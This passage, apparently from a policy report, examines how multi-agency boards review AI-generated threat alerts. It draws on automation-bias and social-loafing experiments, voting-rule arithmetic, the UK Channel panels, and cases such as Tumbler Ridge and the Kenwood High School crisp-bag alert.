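The volunteers' 21% error rate on false matches is close to the 20% of false alerts that the hypothetical board is assumed to confirm. But the volunteers recognised only 67% of true matches, while the board is assumed to confirm 90% of real threats. With the volunteers' error rates, the board would confirm about 40 of the 60 real threats and 92 of the 440 harmless cases. Judging threat files differs from matching faces, and a board has more time and information, but the comparison shows why an agency should measure both how many real threats its board misses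 and how many false alerts it confirms.

At the strictest settings, the share of false matches that people accepted varied almost twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. A rejection rate measured with an agency's old system may therefore not carry over to a new one. Before buying a new system, the agency should have its board review some of that system's false alerts.

A long list of candidates makes the review harder. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes an experiment with professional face examiners in Australia, who made more false identifications and found fewer true matches as the list grew longer. The same paper mentions Robert Williams, whom American police wrongly arrested after a face-recognition search. The examiner had 243 candidates and chose the one the software ranked ninth. The examiner evidently didn't just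 accept the top-ranked candidate, but had many chances to find someone who looked similar.

### When staff overruled wrong scores

People don't always follow a system when it is wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. Experiments with online workers may therefore exaggerate how readily a board would defer to the system.

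A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study this in real decisions. County staff take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each family's risk from 1 to 20. It labeled the highest-risk calls "mandatory", and staff then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so staff sometimes saw a score that was too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the correct scores and compared them with what staff had done.

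Staff were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. They sent calls that should have had the mandatory label for investigation about as often even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. The investigations supported their judgement. In the same band, more than half of the investigated calls whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

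The county staff were worse at noticing when a score was too high than when it was too low. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, and 57% of the calls given that label in error. Below the highest scores, a score that overstated the risk made no clear difference to their decisions. A threat board never sees a record whose score is far too low, so its members can correct only scores that are too high, which is the error the county staff caught less often.

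The study also defines a wrong score narrowly, as one that differs from what the tool would have produced with the right inputs. Staff could look up those inputs and see, for example, a family history that the tool had recorded as zero. The comparison doesn't show how often they would notice that a correctly calculated score was too high or too low for a family.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Staff had the information from the original call and could search the records themselves. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and they could overrule it. A board member may have only a summary of a conversation, see no records except those that produced the score, and have joined long after the system started. The researchers couldn't test which of these advantages mattered most. An agency can at least preserve the skill of working without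 a score by having new members judge some old cases that way.

### Preparing the file

The system flagged every case the board reviews, so an agency can't hide that fact from members. The agency can decide what else they see and in what order.

An alert can show how certain the system is or only its verdict. Mueller and colleagues asked Londoners to compare 160 pairs of faces, of which 10% were mismatches, first unaided and then with the output of face-recognition software. One group saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 meant a match. Another saw only the words "match" or "mismatch". The software was right about every pair, and both groups improved by about the same amount. But people who saw the score gained less confidence when it was close to 0.5, while those who saw only the verdict became just as confident about borderline pairs as about clear ones.

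The group with the bare verdict also leaned further towards answering "match", which is the dangerous error when someone is using another person's passport. A separate group that never saw any computer output leaned about as far, so the graded score seems to have reduced a bias that people already had, rather than the verdict creating one.

General warnings may have less effect. Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that their adviser had undergone extensive testing and others that it was still being tested, and this changed the rate of switching by less than two percentage points. A file should therefore state how uncertain the particular case is, for example "of 100 past cases ranked like this one, 25 were real threats". According to *The message matters*, changing a computer's yes-or-no recommendation affects how well people detect rare cancers, so an agency should also test its wording.

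Even an accurate score may not help members who can only vote yes or no. In an earlier experiment that Mueller and colleagues cite, showing people a similarity score along with the system's verdict did not help when they could answer only "same" or "different". A board could ask each member to estimate the chance that the threat is real before voting.

Members can also read the original evidence and record a provisional vote, with a reason, before they see the system's assessment and score. In both the aircraft experiment and the London one, people gave a first answer in this way and still changed their minds after seeing the advice. Neither experiment included a group that saw the advice from the start, so they don't show how much this order reduces bias. It does leave a record of every change. If members keep switching from "reject" to "confirm" after seeing the score, and can name no new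 evidence, the agency knows that the score is influencing them.

First judgements may not stay independent of the system for long. In the London experiment, people who saw only verdicts soon leaned further towards "match" in their unaided answers as well. A board could limit this by recording first judgements on all of a meeting's cases before opening any of their scores. Hiding the scores permanently would go too far, because members would not see the real difference between a case with a 25% chance and one with a 9% chance.

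A summary written by a language model needs more care than a score. It can omit the fact that would clear someone or include an invented one that incriminates them, and it may read so smoothly that nobody checks the source. Experiments with scores and verdicts can't show how reviewers would react to such summaries. Edakoth and colleagues expect conversational AI to improve how systems share information with reviewers, but call for more research on how to use it.

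Until there is better evidence, the safest course is to put the original messages or bookings beside the summary and link each claim to its source passage. The Allegheny County study supports this, though it can't isolate the effect of the originals. Members with 18 minutes for a case can't read a year of messages, so an analyst who hasn't seen the summary should choose which passages to show them. The agency can then test this itself by planting an error in some summaries of seeded cases and comparing members who have the originals with members who don't.

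The file can also include evidence against the alert. Someone outside the team that runs the system would spend an hour looking for evidence of an innocent explanation, such as the employer's letter about the sudden trip. This should counteract the tendency to look only for evidence that supports the alert, but it could also make members too ready to dismiss it. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which people were reluctant to report cancers until exaggerated feedback about missed ones made them too ready to report them.

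Members may also overrule a system that is right. No participant in the London experiment matched the software's perfect record, although they all knew it had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier faces.

Suppose a page of innocent explanations cut the board's false approvals from 88 to 44 but raised the number of real threats it rejected from 6 to 12. The board would spare about seven harmless people for each extra threat it rejected. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how severe the action is. Before making the page standard, the agency should test it on seeded cases that include both real threats and harmless people, because with only harmless people, any increase in rejections would look like an improvement.

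## Deciding as several agencies

A single careful reviewer could follow all of this advice and would cost far less than a board. Each additional agency is worth including only if it adds something the first reviewer lacks.

An agency's most useful contribution is usually its own records. Suppose the system flags a man who has bought a large amount of fertiliser and written angrily about his local council. The system lacks two facts that the agencies hold. The agriculture department knows that he farms 200 hectares, which explains the purchase, and the police know that he has twice threatened councillors in person, which makes his writing more worrying.

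Agencies also differ in expertise, duties and interests. A psychiatric nurse may recognise an illness in messages that a detective reads as a plan. If the sender is 15, social services have a legal duty to protect him and a reason to object to an arrest. Social workers can also object more freely than a junior police officer, because the police don't decide their promotions.

The UK's Channel panels, which decide whether to offer support to people at risk of being drawn into terrorism, show some of these benefits. The National Audit Office's *Stronger Home Office oversight needed as Prevent referrals hit record high* reports that drawing on policing, health, education and social care gives panels a fuller picture of each person.

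But several agencies can also make the same mistake. They may all rely on one file, each may assume that another has checked it, and the others may defer to the agency that runs the system because it knows the software best.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose each of five agencies wrongly accepts a false alert 30% of the time, and the board acts only if all five accept. If their errors are independent, all five will accept 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of false alerts. The hypothetical board would confirm about one of its 440 false alerts.

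Now suppose the file misleads every agency in 20% of the false alerts, perhaps because the summary omits the line showing that a threat was a joke. At least 20% of the false alerts then get through, however many agencies sit on the board. Each agency's error rate is still 30% in both columns of the table.

| Agencies that must all agree | False alerts confirmed if errors are independent | False alerts confirmed if the file misleads everyone in 20% of cases |
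|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 132 | 132 |
| 2 | 40 | 94 |
| 3 | 12 | 89 |
| 5 | 1 | 88 |

When all the agencies review the same file, adding a second agency helps a little and adding more hardly helps at all. Reducing the share of misleading files from 20% to 10% would spare 44 harmless people, more than any number of extra agencies could.

Separate records can also share an error. Suppose an old alert from the AI system led the police to record a woman as a suspected smuggler, and customs later copied that record. If the system flags her again, both agencies will report concerns that seem independent, although both came from the earlier alert. Each agency should therefore say where and when it got its information.

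According to the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques* (2026), a single assessment document follows each Channel case from the first police assessment to the panel, and this has made decisions better and more consistent. A shared document keeps agencies from working with different versions of the facts, but it also passes any early mistake on to all of them. The National Audit Office found that panels often had to decide with incomplete data because partner organisations were slow to answer requests. A board should have each agency state in writing whether it searched its records and found nothing or has not searched them yet. Otherwise, members may take a late reply to mean there was nothing to find.

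### Do two people check more than one?

Adding people can also make each of them less careful. People sometimes put less effort into a task because others share it, which psychologists call social loafing. In early experiments, people pulled less hard on a rope when others were pulling too.

Skitka tested whether a second crew member would reduce automation bias in simulated flights, with 48 students flying alone and 48 pairs. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and a second person made no significant difference to either figure. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they could not watch the instruments all the time.

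Teaching crews about automation bias worked better than adding a second person. Crews taught about it followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This lends some support to the AI Act's awareness rule, although these crews still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. An on-screen reminder to verify each instruction had no effect.

Skitka counted errors, while Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, directly measured how often people checked automated decisions in a simulated chemical plant. Each of the 36 participants could verify 144 decisions while doing two other tasks. People working alone fully checked 112 on average, while those who believed that a partner shared the job checked 85. Together, each pair covered an average of 125, not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked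 as often as people working alone and chosen independently what to check, they would have covered about 137.

The same paper cites a calculation by Sagan, who wrote about guards at nuclear sites, in which large teams become less reliable than one person. Suppose, for example, that one inspector working alone catches 90% of faults, and each added colleague lowers everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two inspectors would together catch 94%, but five would catch only 83%. Nobody has shown that effort on a threat board falls this steeply, but the possibility is a reason not to add agencies just to make the board look thorough.

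People seem to loaf less when they expect someone to look at their own work. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people in pairs who expected feedback only on the team's result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their combined results were no better than one person's. People in pairs who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better. A board can give individual feedback by recording each member's judgement and later telling members how they did on seeded cases.

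*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) examines people who inspect the same material one after the other. Participants searched 320 images made to resemble mammograms for a letter E hidden in visual noise, uncovering each image bit by bit with the mouse. Only 10% of the images contained the letter.

In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, and Cymek found no loafing. Individuals found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two independent inspectors. Pairs also made more false alarms, 3 per session compared with 1.6 for individuals, because a mark by either person counted.

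In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but were generated by a script. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from the second inspectors' time. The gap within pairs may therefore have arisen partly because the first inspectors worked harder, knowing that someone would see their marks. In the last quarter of the session the script marked nothing, as if the partner had become tired. Pairs still found 67% of the targets in that quarter, compared with 36% for individuals.

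Cymek's results are more encouraging than the earlier ones, possibly because participants had only one task. In a previous study that Cymek describes, second inspectors who had other work to do and could see a reliable partner's results checked much less than people working alone.

These experiments differ from a threat board, where the software always inspects first and the board always knows what the software marked. Cymek's scripted partner sometimes missed a target but never marked a harmless letter, so the experiment can't show how often a second inspector would remove a wrong mark. Removing wrong marks is most of a board's work. The wrong instructions in Skitka's experiment are a closer comparison, and there the second person didn't help.

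The participants were also mostly students who knew the same things as their partners. Cymek cites research showing that people loaf more when their work duplicates someone else's. A board can avoid this by asking each agency a question that only it can answer, such as asking customs whether it has ever searched the traveller. Laboratory tasks can show that loafing happens and what increases or reduces it, but not how much a police officer and a doctor will loaf when they have to sign an arrest decision.

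### When a group follows the machine

None of those experiments let people debate a case. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three people. Participants read profiles of real defendants, each with a prediction from COMPAS, a risk-scoring program that American courts have used, and predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Groups had to agree on an answer in a chatroom.

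Groups followed the program 68% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 53% for individuals. Groups were also less likely to reject it when it was right, which largely offset those errors. Groups were correct in 57.8% of cases and individuals in 55.3%, which is not a significant difference.

One reason may be that having to reach a consensus gave the program extra influence. In the chat logs, some groups that couldn't agree used the program's answer as a tiebreaker, and one member wrote, "let's just go with the machine". The members were online workers who all saw the same profile and had no records of their own, so a real board would probably do better. It should still have a rule that a tied vote leaves the case open until someone finds new evidence, and that the score is never used to break the tie.

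Members write provisional votes before seeing the score, and they can send these to the board's secretary before the discussion. Nobody should see another agency's vote until all have arrived. This stops the first speaker's mistake from spreading, though it doesn't remove an error in the shared file. The agency that runs the system should speak last and shouldn't chair the meeting. Cymek cites interviews with hospital staff which found that people double-checking medicines tended to defer to authority, and a junior official from a small agency may do the same.

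A board can also assign a member to argue against the alert. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, gave this job to a language model. Members of 120 groups first made their own predictions, then saw an AI recommendation, discussed the case and decided by majority. Groups were slightly more accurate when the model challenged the AI's recommendation and replied to their arguments, but they didn't follow wrong recommendations significantly less often. Challenging the majority opinion instead brought no clear benefit. Groups in which the model challenged the AI's recommendation and replied were the most accurate but rated their own performance lowest, so a board shouldn't drop the practice just because members dislike it.

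The paper also reviews research on people in this role. Dissent is most persuasive when the dissenter believes it, and people who only play the part may argue weakly or worry about losing their colleagues' acceptance. Rotating the role among agencies would spread that burden. But if one agency already has doubts, it should make the case, because it is likely to argue better than an agency that is only taking its turn.

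### Unanimity or majority

The voting rule affects how many real threats the board misses and how many harmless cases it confirms as threats. Suppose each of five agencies would confirm 90% of real threats and 30% of harmless cases. The table shows how the hypothetical board would decide its 60 real threats and 440 harmless cases under each rule. The last column again assumes that the file misleads every agency in 20% of the harmless cases.

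| Votes needed to confirm | Real threats confirmed | Harmless cases confirmed, independent errors | Harmless cases confirmed, partly shared errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60 | 366 | 259 |
| 2 | 60 | 208 | 130 |
| 3 | 59 | 72 | 94 |
| 4 | 55 | 14 | 88 |
| 5 | 35 | 1 | 88 |

If any one agency can confirm a case, the board catches nearly every real threat it sees but also acts against most of the harmless people. Cymek's pairs worked under the same rule, which is why they found more targets and raised more false alarms. If the agencies must be unanimous, any one of them can block action, and the board rejects 25 of the 60 threats.

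The value of requiring unanimity depends on whether the agencies' errors are independent. If they are, requiring all five votes instead of three spares 71 more harmless people but misses 24 more real threats. That might be justified if the action is an armed raid and the threats are minor. If the errors are partly shared, the same change spares only about six more harmless people and still misses the 24 threats, which would almost never be worthwhile.

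A board can learn which column of the table it resembles by recording separate votes on harmless seeded cases. If each of the five agencies accepts 30% of them and their errors are independent, all five will accept the same case about once in 400. If this happens one time in five, the agencies are probably relying on the same misleading evidence, and the files should be improved before the voting rule is changed. The table assumes that agencies miss real threats independently. If a file made a real threat look harmless to all five, even the one-vote rule would miss it.

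The rules must also cover absences. If the board decides by a majority of those present and only three agencies attend, two votes are enough. Requiring a majority of all members prevents this, but an agency could then block a case by staying away. Letting each agency send a deputy who can vote solves both problems.

A vote can also hide a disagreement about the board's purpose. The National Audit Office found that the Home Office and counter-terrorism police had no shared view of when people who are fixated on violence but have no clear ideology should qualify for Channel support. Two board members could agree on what such a person had done and still vote differently. The board should agree on its threshold in advance so that members vote on the evidence.

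Members who lose a vote should record their reasons under their own names. If the police later find that the person was harmless, the board can see whether anyone noticed the decisive fact and why the others dismissed it. An agency that always or never dissents may be giving the files little thought.

### Who chooses the cases

Channel is part of Prevent, the UK programme that tries to stop people becoming terrorists. Anyone can refer a person to Prevent, which received a record 10,293 referrals in the year to September 2025. Specialist police officers assess each referral, and their assessment underpins the decision on whether it goes to a Channel panel, according to the Home Office's *Prevent programme factsheet 2026* (2026). The local authority chairs the panel, and the support it offers is voluntary, as The Week's *Prevent and the changing landscape of British extremism* explains. Several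 agencies sit on the panels, but it is mostly the police who select the cases.

The Week reports that only 17% of referrals in 2024–25 became Channel cases. Littlewood's *The Children's Commissioner is blaming Prevent for problems* cites government figures showing that panels accept 82% of the violence-fixated people who reach them and 88% of Islamist and far-right cases. The figures cover different periods, but together they suggest that only about a fifth of referrals reach a panel, and that most people who drop out do so before several agencies have discussed them.

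The Southport attacker, who killed three girls in 2024, had been referred to Prevent three times between 2019 and 2021. Each time, the initial assessment found him unsuitable, and he never went to Channel, according to the *Prevent Learning Review*, an official study of how Prevent handled him. A panel might also have turned him away, but its doctors and teachers had no chance to disagree with the police.

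Littlewood, who has worked in the programme, uses the acceptance rates to argue that Prevent does not turn violence-fixated children away for lacking an ideology. The rates are good evidence about the panels but little evidence about the children whom the police filter out first. The Children's Commissioner's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* found that at least 65% of referrals of children by schools and colleges went back to the school or college, and that in 93% of those cases the child received no support from Prevent. Many of those children may not have needed any. Having health and education staff, as well as police, review a sample of the returned cases would help settle the dispute.

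Outside the meeting, it can also become unclear which agency is responsible for a case. HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, found in *Safeguarding arrangements for people at risk of radicalisation have not kept pace* that counter-terrorism police, local police and their partners don't manage risk collectively and that their accountability is unclear. A board can make this less likely by naming one agency to follow up each case, including those the board rejects.

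Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls for an American AI Threat Fusion Center where security agencies and leading AI companies would share classified information, with priority for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The companies would report suspicious users, and the agencies would combine those reports with their own intelligence. The center would analyse threats rather than vote on individual users, but it raises the same problem of selection because it would depend on private companies for many of its cases.

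Unlike a Channel panel, the center could influence the filter, because Hersman wants government intelligence to inform how companies design their classifiers. An agency that knew which laboratory supplies a hostile group was seeking could help a company look for questions about those supplies. But if every company tuned its classifier to the same intelligence, they could all miss the same unfamiliar plot.

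Hersman also wants companies to sanitise their reports appropriately, which would protect users' privacy. But if that meant removing names and account details, the agencies couldn't check a user against their own records, and they would all have to rely on the company's description of the case.

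## Carrying the decision into action

A board can judge a case correctly and still leave a dangerous person alone or expose a harmless one to the police. Suppose the hypothetical board may act only when it finds a plan for violence in the near future. It recognises 54 of the 60 real threats it receives, but only 18 of those files mention a date or a weapon. The agencies act on those 18 and do nothing about the other 36. More time with the files wouldn't help, because the members had already judged them correctly and the rule stopped them from acting.

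### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 a ChatGPT user from Tumbler Ridge, a town of 2,700 people in British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence over several days, and OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. Employees debated whether the messages pointed to a real attack, and some wanted to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided against contacting the police, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

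On 10 February 2026 the user, aged 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then a teaching assistant and five pupils at the nearby school, and then herself.

At the time of the ban, OpenAI told the police about a user only if it saw an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The company had the attacker's messages but no access to police files. The police had visited her home several times over her mental health and had temporarily removed firearms from it, but they did not have the messages. A board that included both the company and the police would have had a stronger case for at least another visit. Nobody can know whether that visit would have prevented the attack, since earlier ones did not.

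O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence 16 days after the attack. The company had found no "credible and imminent planning" in June. It had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would refer the same account to the police.

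The letter suggests that the old rule was at fault. But the leaders may also have applied it too strictly, since some of their staff wanted to call the police at the time. Outsiders would need to read the conversation to tell which. British Columbia's attorney general said in September 2026 that OpenAI had refused to share it with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province's lawsuit, filed in California, accuses the company of failing to warn the police. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of not delivering the safety reforms it promised afterwards. No court has tested these allegations.

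The date of the rule change also matters. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which was probably before the attack. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked for the exact date. If the new criteria were already in force that winter, OpenAI's records contained a banned account that met them, and the company could have found it by rereading old cases.

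A board that lowers its threshold for action should therefore reread the cases it rejected under the old one. The hypothetical board rejects 358 cases a year, and at five minutes each, one person could reread them in about 30 hours. After the shooting, Canadian officials asked OpenAI to do a similar review of its previously flagged cases, according to CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026).

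### What the threshold should say

Under the revised process that OpenAI described in April 2026, reviewers can dismiss a flagged conversation, treat it as a breach of the company's rules or pass it on for closer review. Staff investigate a limited number of cases in depth, assessing the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI still notifies the police only of an "imminent and credible risk". The company now accepts more kinds of evidence, but the test has hardly changed, so a user who seems likely to attack months from now might still not meet it.

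The Tumbler Ridge attack came more than seven months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been right that nothing was imminent in June. Requiring imminence serves a purpose, because many people who talk about violence never commit any. A prediction about what someone will do in eight months is weak grounds for an arrest, though it may be enough to justify a phone call from a nurse. A board could therefore write its threshold so that the likelihood and severity of the harm determine whether to act and how forcefully, and imminence determines how quickly.

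For likelihood, a simple rule is to take an action if

chance that the threat is real > harm to a harmless person ÷ (harm to a harmless person + harm prevented if the threat is real).

Suppose an attack does ten times as much harm as a wrongful arrest, and an arrest prevents nine attacks in ten. If arrest is the only option, the board should order one when the chance of a real threat exceeds 10%. Now suppose police could visit the person instead, and a visit does a twentieth of the harm of an arrest and prevents half of all attacks. The board should then order a visit when the chance exceeds 1%, and an arrest only when it exceeds about 19%, because a visit provides more than half the benefit of an arrest for much less harm.

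These numbers are invented, and both thresholds for arrest would be far lower for a mass shooting. But having the option of a visit would still roughly double the probability needed to justify an arrest. In the hypothetical system, about 9% of the cases ranked 101 to 500 are real threats, so the board would send someone to talk to the person unless something in the file raised that estimate.

With a written rule, board members can also tell whether they disagree about how dangerous someone is or about whether that is dangerous enough to act on. More evidence can settle the first question, but they should refer the second to whoever wrote the threshold.

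Someone also has to make the final decision. OpenAI's leaders had a legitimate reason for caution, since sending police to a harmless user causes distress and exposes private conversations. But if staff who disagree can appeal only to the same leaders, no one else can correct the leaders' mistakes. A board could let any two members take a refused case to an outside clinician or police officer, without naming the user, and reopen it if the outsider agrees with them.

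O'Leary's letter commits OpenAI to work with the Canadian government and experts on its referral criteria. Outsiders would then have influence over the criteria but no vote on individual cases. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* quotes the minister as saying he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the commitments.

### More referrals and more mistakes

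Ministers pressed OpenAI to report more users, but Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, warned in the CityNews article that stricter reporting would wrongly flag more people. Automatic reports of child abuse images had flagged parents who photographed a child in the bath, and innocent people had struggled to get their names off no-fly lists.

The ministers and Leyton-Brown can both be right. Suppose a company bans 2,000 users a year over violent messages, and ten of them are planning attacks. Under a strict rule, it refers 100 users to the police, including four of the ten. Under a looser rule, it refers 800, including eight of the ten. The extra 700 referrals include four more attackers and 696 harmless people, or 174 harmless people for each additional attacker.

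Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on what the police do next. If two officers spend two hours on each visit, the extra referrals take 2,800 hours a year, less than the working time of two full-time officers. But if the police respond to every referral with a raid, the looser rule subjects almost 700 harmless people to one. Leyton-Brown's examples are therefore a stronger argument against harsh, automatic consequences than against referrals. OpenAI's staff read a case before referring it, which should catch some of the fiction and role-play, but they can't check a claim about a weapon or a grudge as the police can.

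OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter of 2026, about two a day, in its 30 October post *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. The post does not break the figure down by outcome or place, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out. OpenAI has promised a first safety report in early 2027 but has not said whether it will include that breakdown. The company wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and, as Rijo notes, linked to two news stories in support.

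Police in Brazil say a farmer spent two months discussing with ChatGPT how to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers, according to *В Бразилии фермера арестовали за обсуждение убийства сына с ChatGPT*, the Kyrgyz news site vb.kg's account of a BBC report. OpenAI told the FBI about the conversations, the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and state police arrested him. They found a noose and bottles of unknown substances at his home, and he had searched for information about poisons. His lawyer says he was writing nonsense and took no practical steps. After 54 days in custody, he was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

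The arrest may have prevented a murder, or it may have led to a long detention over empty talk. Investigators were still examining the man's phone to find out. The case is also poor evidence for the third-quarter figure. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in detention, so he was arrested on about 20 June, and OpenAI must have made the referral in the second quarter.

His messages reportedly set 20 June as the deadline for killing the boy, so the warning may have reached the local police, through the FBI and the ministry, with almost no time left to act. A board should know in advance whom to call in each place and set a time limit for each handover. In the letter, O'Leary promises direct contacts with the Canadian police, which would remove at least one step.

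Investigators may also receive incomplete information. The farmer's lawyer complains that OpenAI gave them what the farmer had typed but not ChatGPT's replies, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had encouraged him. A board that receives only one side of a conversation should ask for the other before it decides on anything more serious than a visit. OpenAI (2026) says in its policy on government requests that it will disclose user data in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury.

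### Responses short of the police

In June 2025 OpenAI could reportedly ban the user, call the police or do both. A ban stops someone from using the service, but it doesn't make them less dangerous, and the company can no longer see what they write. The Tumbler Ridge attacker used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name. A company that bans someone over a possible attack should therefore decide at the same time whether anyone else needs to know.

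OpenAI has since added milder steps. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These steps barely inconvenience a harmless novelist, so OpenAI can use them on weak evidence. They are unlikely to stop a determined person, who can open another account or use another company's model.

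Telling the family is a stronger step. Since July 2026 OpenAI has notified parents when it deactivates a teenager's linked account for breaking its rules on violence. A parent can lock away a gun the same evening, without creating a police record. But the notice reaches only parents who have linked their accounts, and they may be in danger themselves. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed her mother first, and in the Brazilian case the alleged target was the user's own child. Someone should check who is being threatened before sending such a notice. The agency should also test whether notices arrive. CNA cites a report by Common Sense Media, a non-profit, which found that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

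A board drawn from several agencies has more options than a company because a doctor, a social worker or a teacher can approach the person. The table shows how the hypothetical board might set out its responses, but an agency would have to choose its own limits.

| Response | When to use it | Time limit | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the agencies' own records again | Doubt that better records could settle | 7 days | Any member |
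| Offer of support from a health or social worker | A small chance of serious harm | 7 days | Two agencies |
| Police visit, including a check on firearms | A small chance of serious harm and access to weapons | 48 hours | Two agencies, one of them the police |
| Search or arrest | A substantial chance of serious harm, and legal grounds | Same day | The full board, or duty members if the danger is immediate |

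The time limits run from the moment the system flags the case. Each response also needs a date on which someone checks whether it worked. If a social worker knocks twice and nobody answers, the case should go back to the board. A decision to do nothing needs a date too, perhaps three months ahead, when someone looks for new information. A time limit would at least have made the delay in the Manchester case visible.

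Mild options can also do harm if the board uses them too freely. Suppose it sends a police officer, as a precaution, to each of 300 harmless people whose cases it would otherwise have rejected. Nobody suffers much, but 300 people get an unexplained visit and perhaps a police record. The board should reject a case when the evidence doesn't meet even the lowest threshold, and it should count visits as actions.

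### Kenwood High School

At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, the harm came after the reviewers had done their job. On 20 October 2025, four pupils were waiting for a ride home after football practice when Omnilert, the software that scans the county's school cameras for guns, mistook one pupil's bag of crisps for a weapon. The table follows the official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except for the time of dispatch, which comes from a lawsuit by the pupils.

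| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | The police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four pupils to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the lawsuit as described in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* says the police detained all four and searched one.

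Maryland's inspector general for education investigated, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the findings. The alert had gone to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the video from a link in a text message, paused it and zoomed in on the pupil's hand. The cancellation arrived as another text message, which is easy to overlook while studying an enlarged image on a phone. The principal told investigators she noticed it only after the police told her the grounds were clear.

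The pupils sued in November 2026. Their lawyers say the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. They also say the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on either claim. If the principal missed the message, the fault lies mostly with how the system sent it. If she saw it and called anyway, the reviewers lacked the power to enforce the cancellation. In either case, a cancelled alert could reach the police without anyone checking its status.

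The warning also became more convincing as people passed it on. The software had flagged something that looked like a gun, and three people had decided that it wasn't one. The first officer arrived nineteen minutes after the alert, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds like an eyewitness account. A dispatcher could have found the error by asking whether the caller had seen the weapon in person or in an alert. If the caller saw it only in an alert, the dispatcher can check with the reviewers before telling officers that someone is armed.

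The alert may have made the threat look more certain than it was. According to the lawsuit, the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, and Omnilert's staff had approved the image before sending it. But the inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. If the alert had shown that rate beside the confidence rating, the principal might have called the safety office again.

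### Who receives the alert and the cancellation

The district says that people outside the review team receive alerts "for awareness purposes". There is a good argument for this for gun alerts, because a principal who learns of a real attacker two minutes earlier can lock the doors that much sooner. But every extra recipient could also act on an alert that the reviewers have cancelled.

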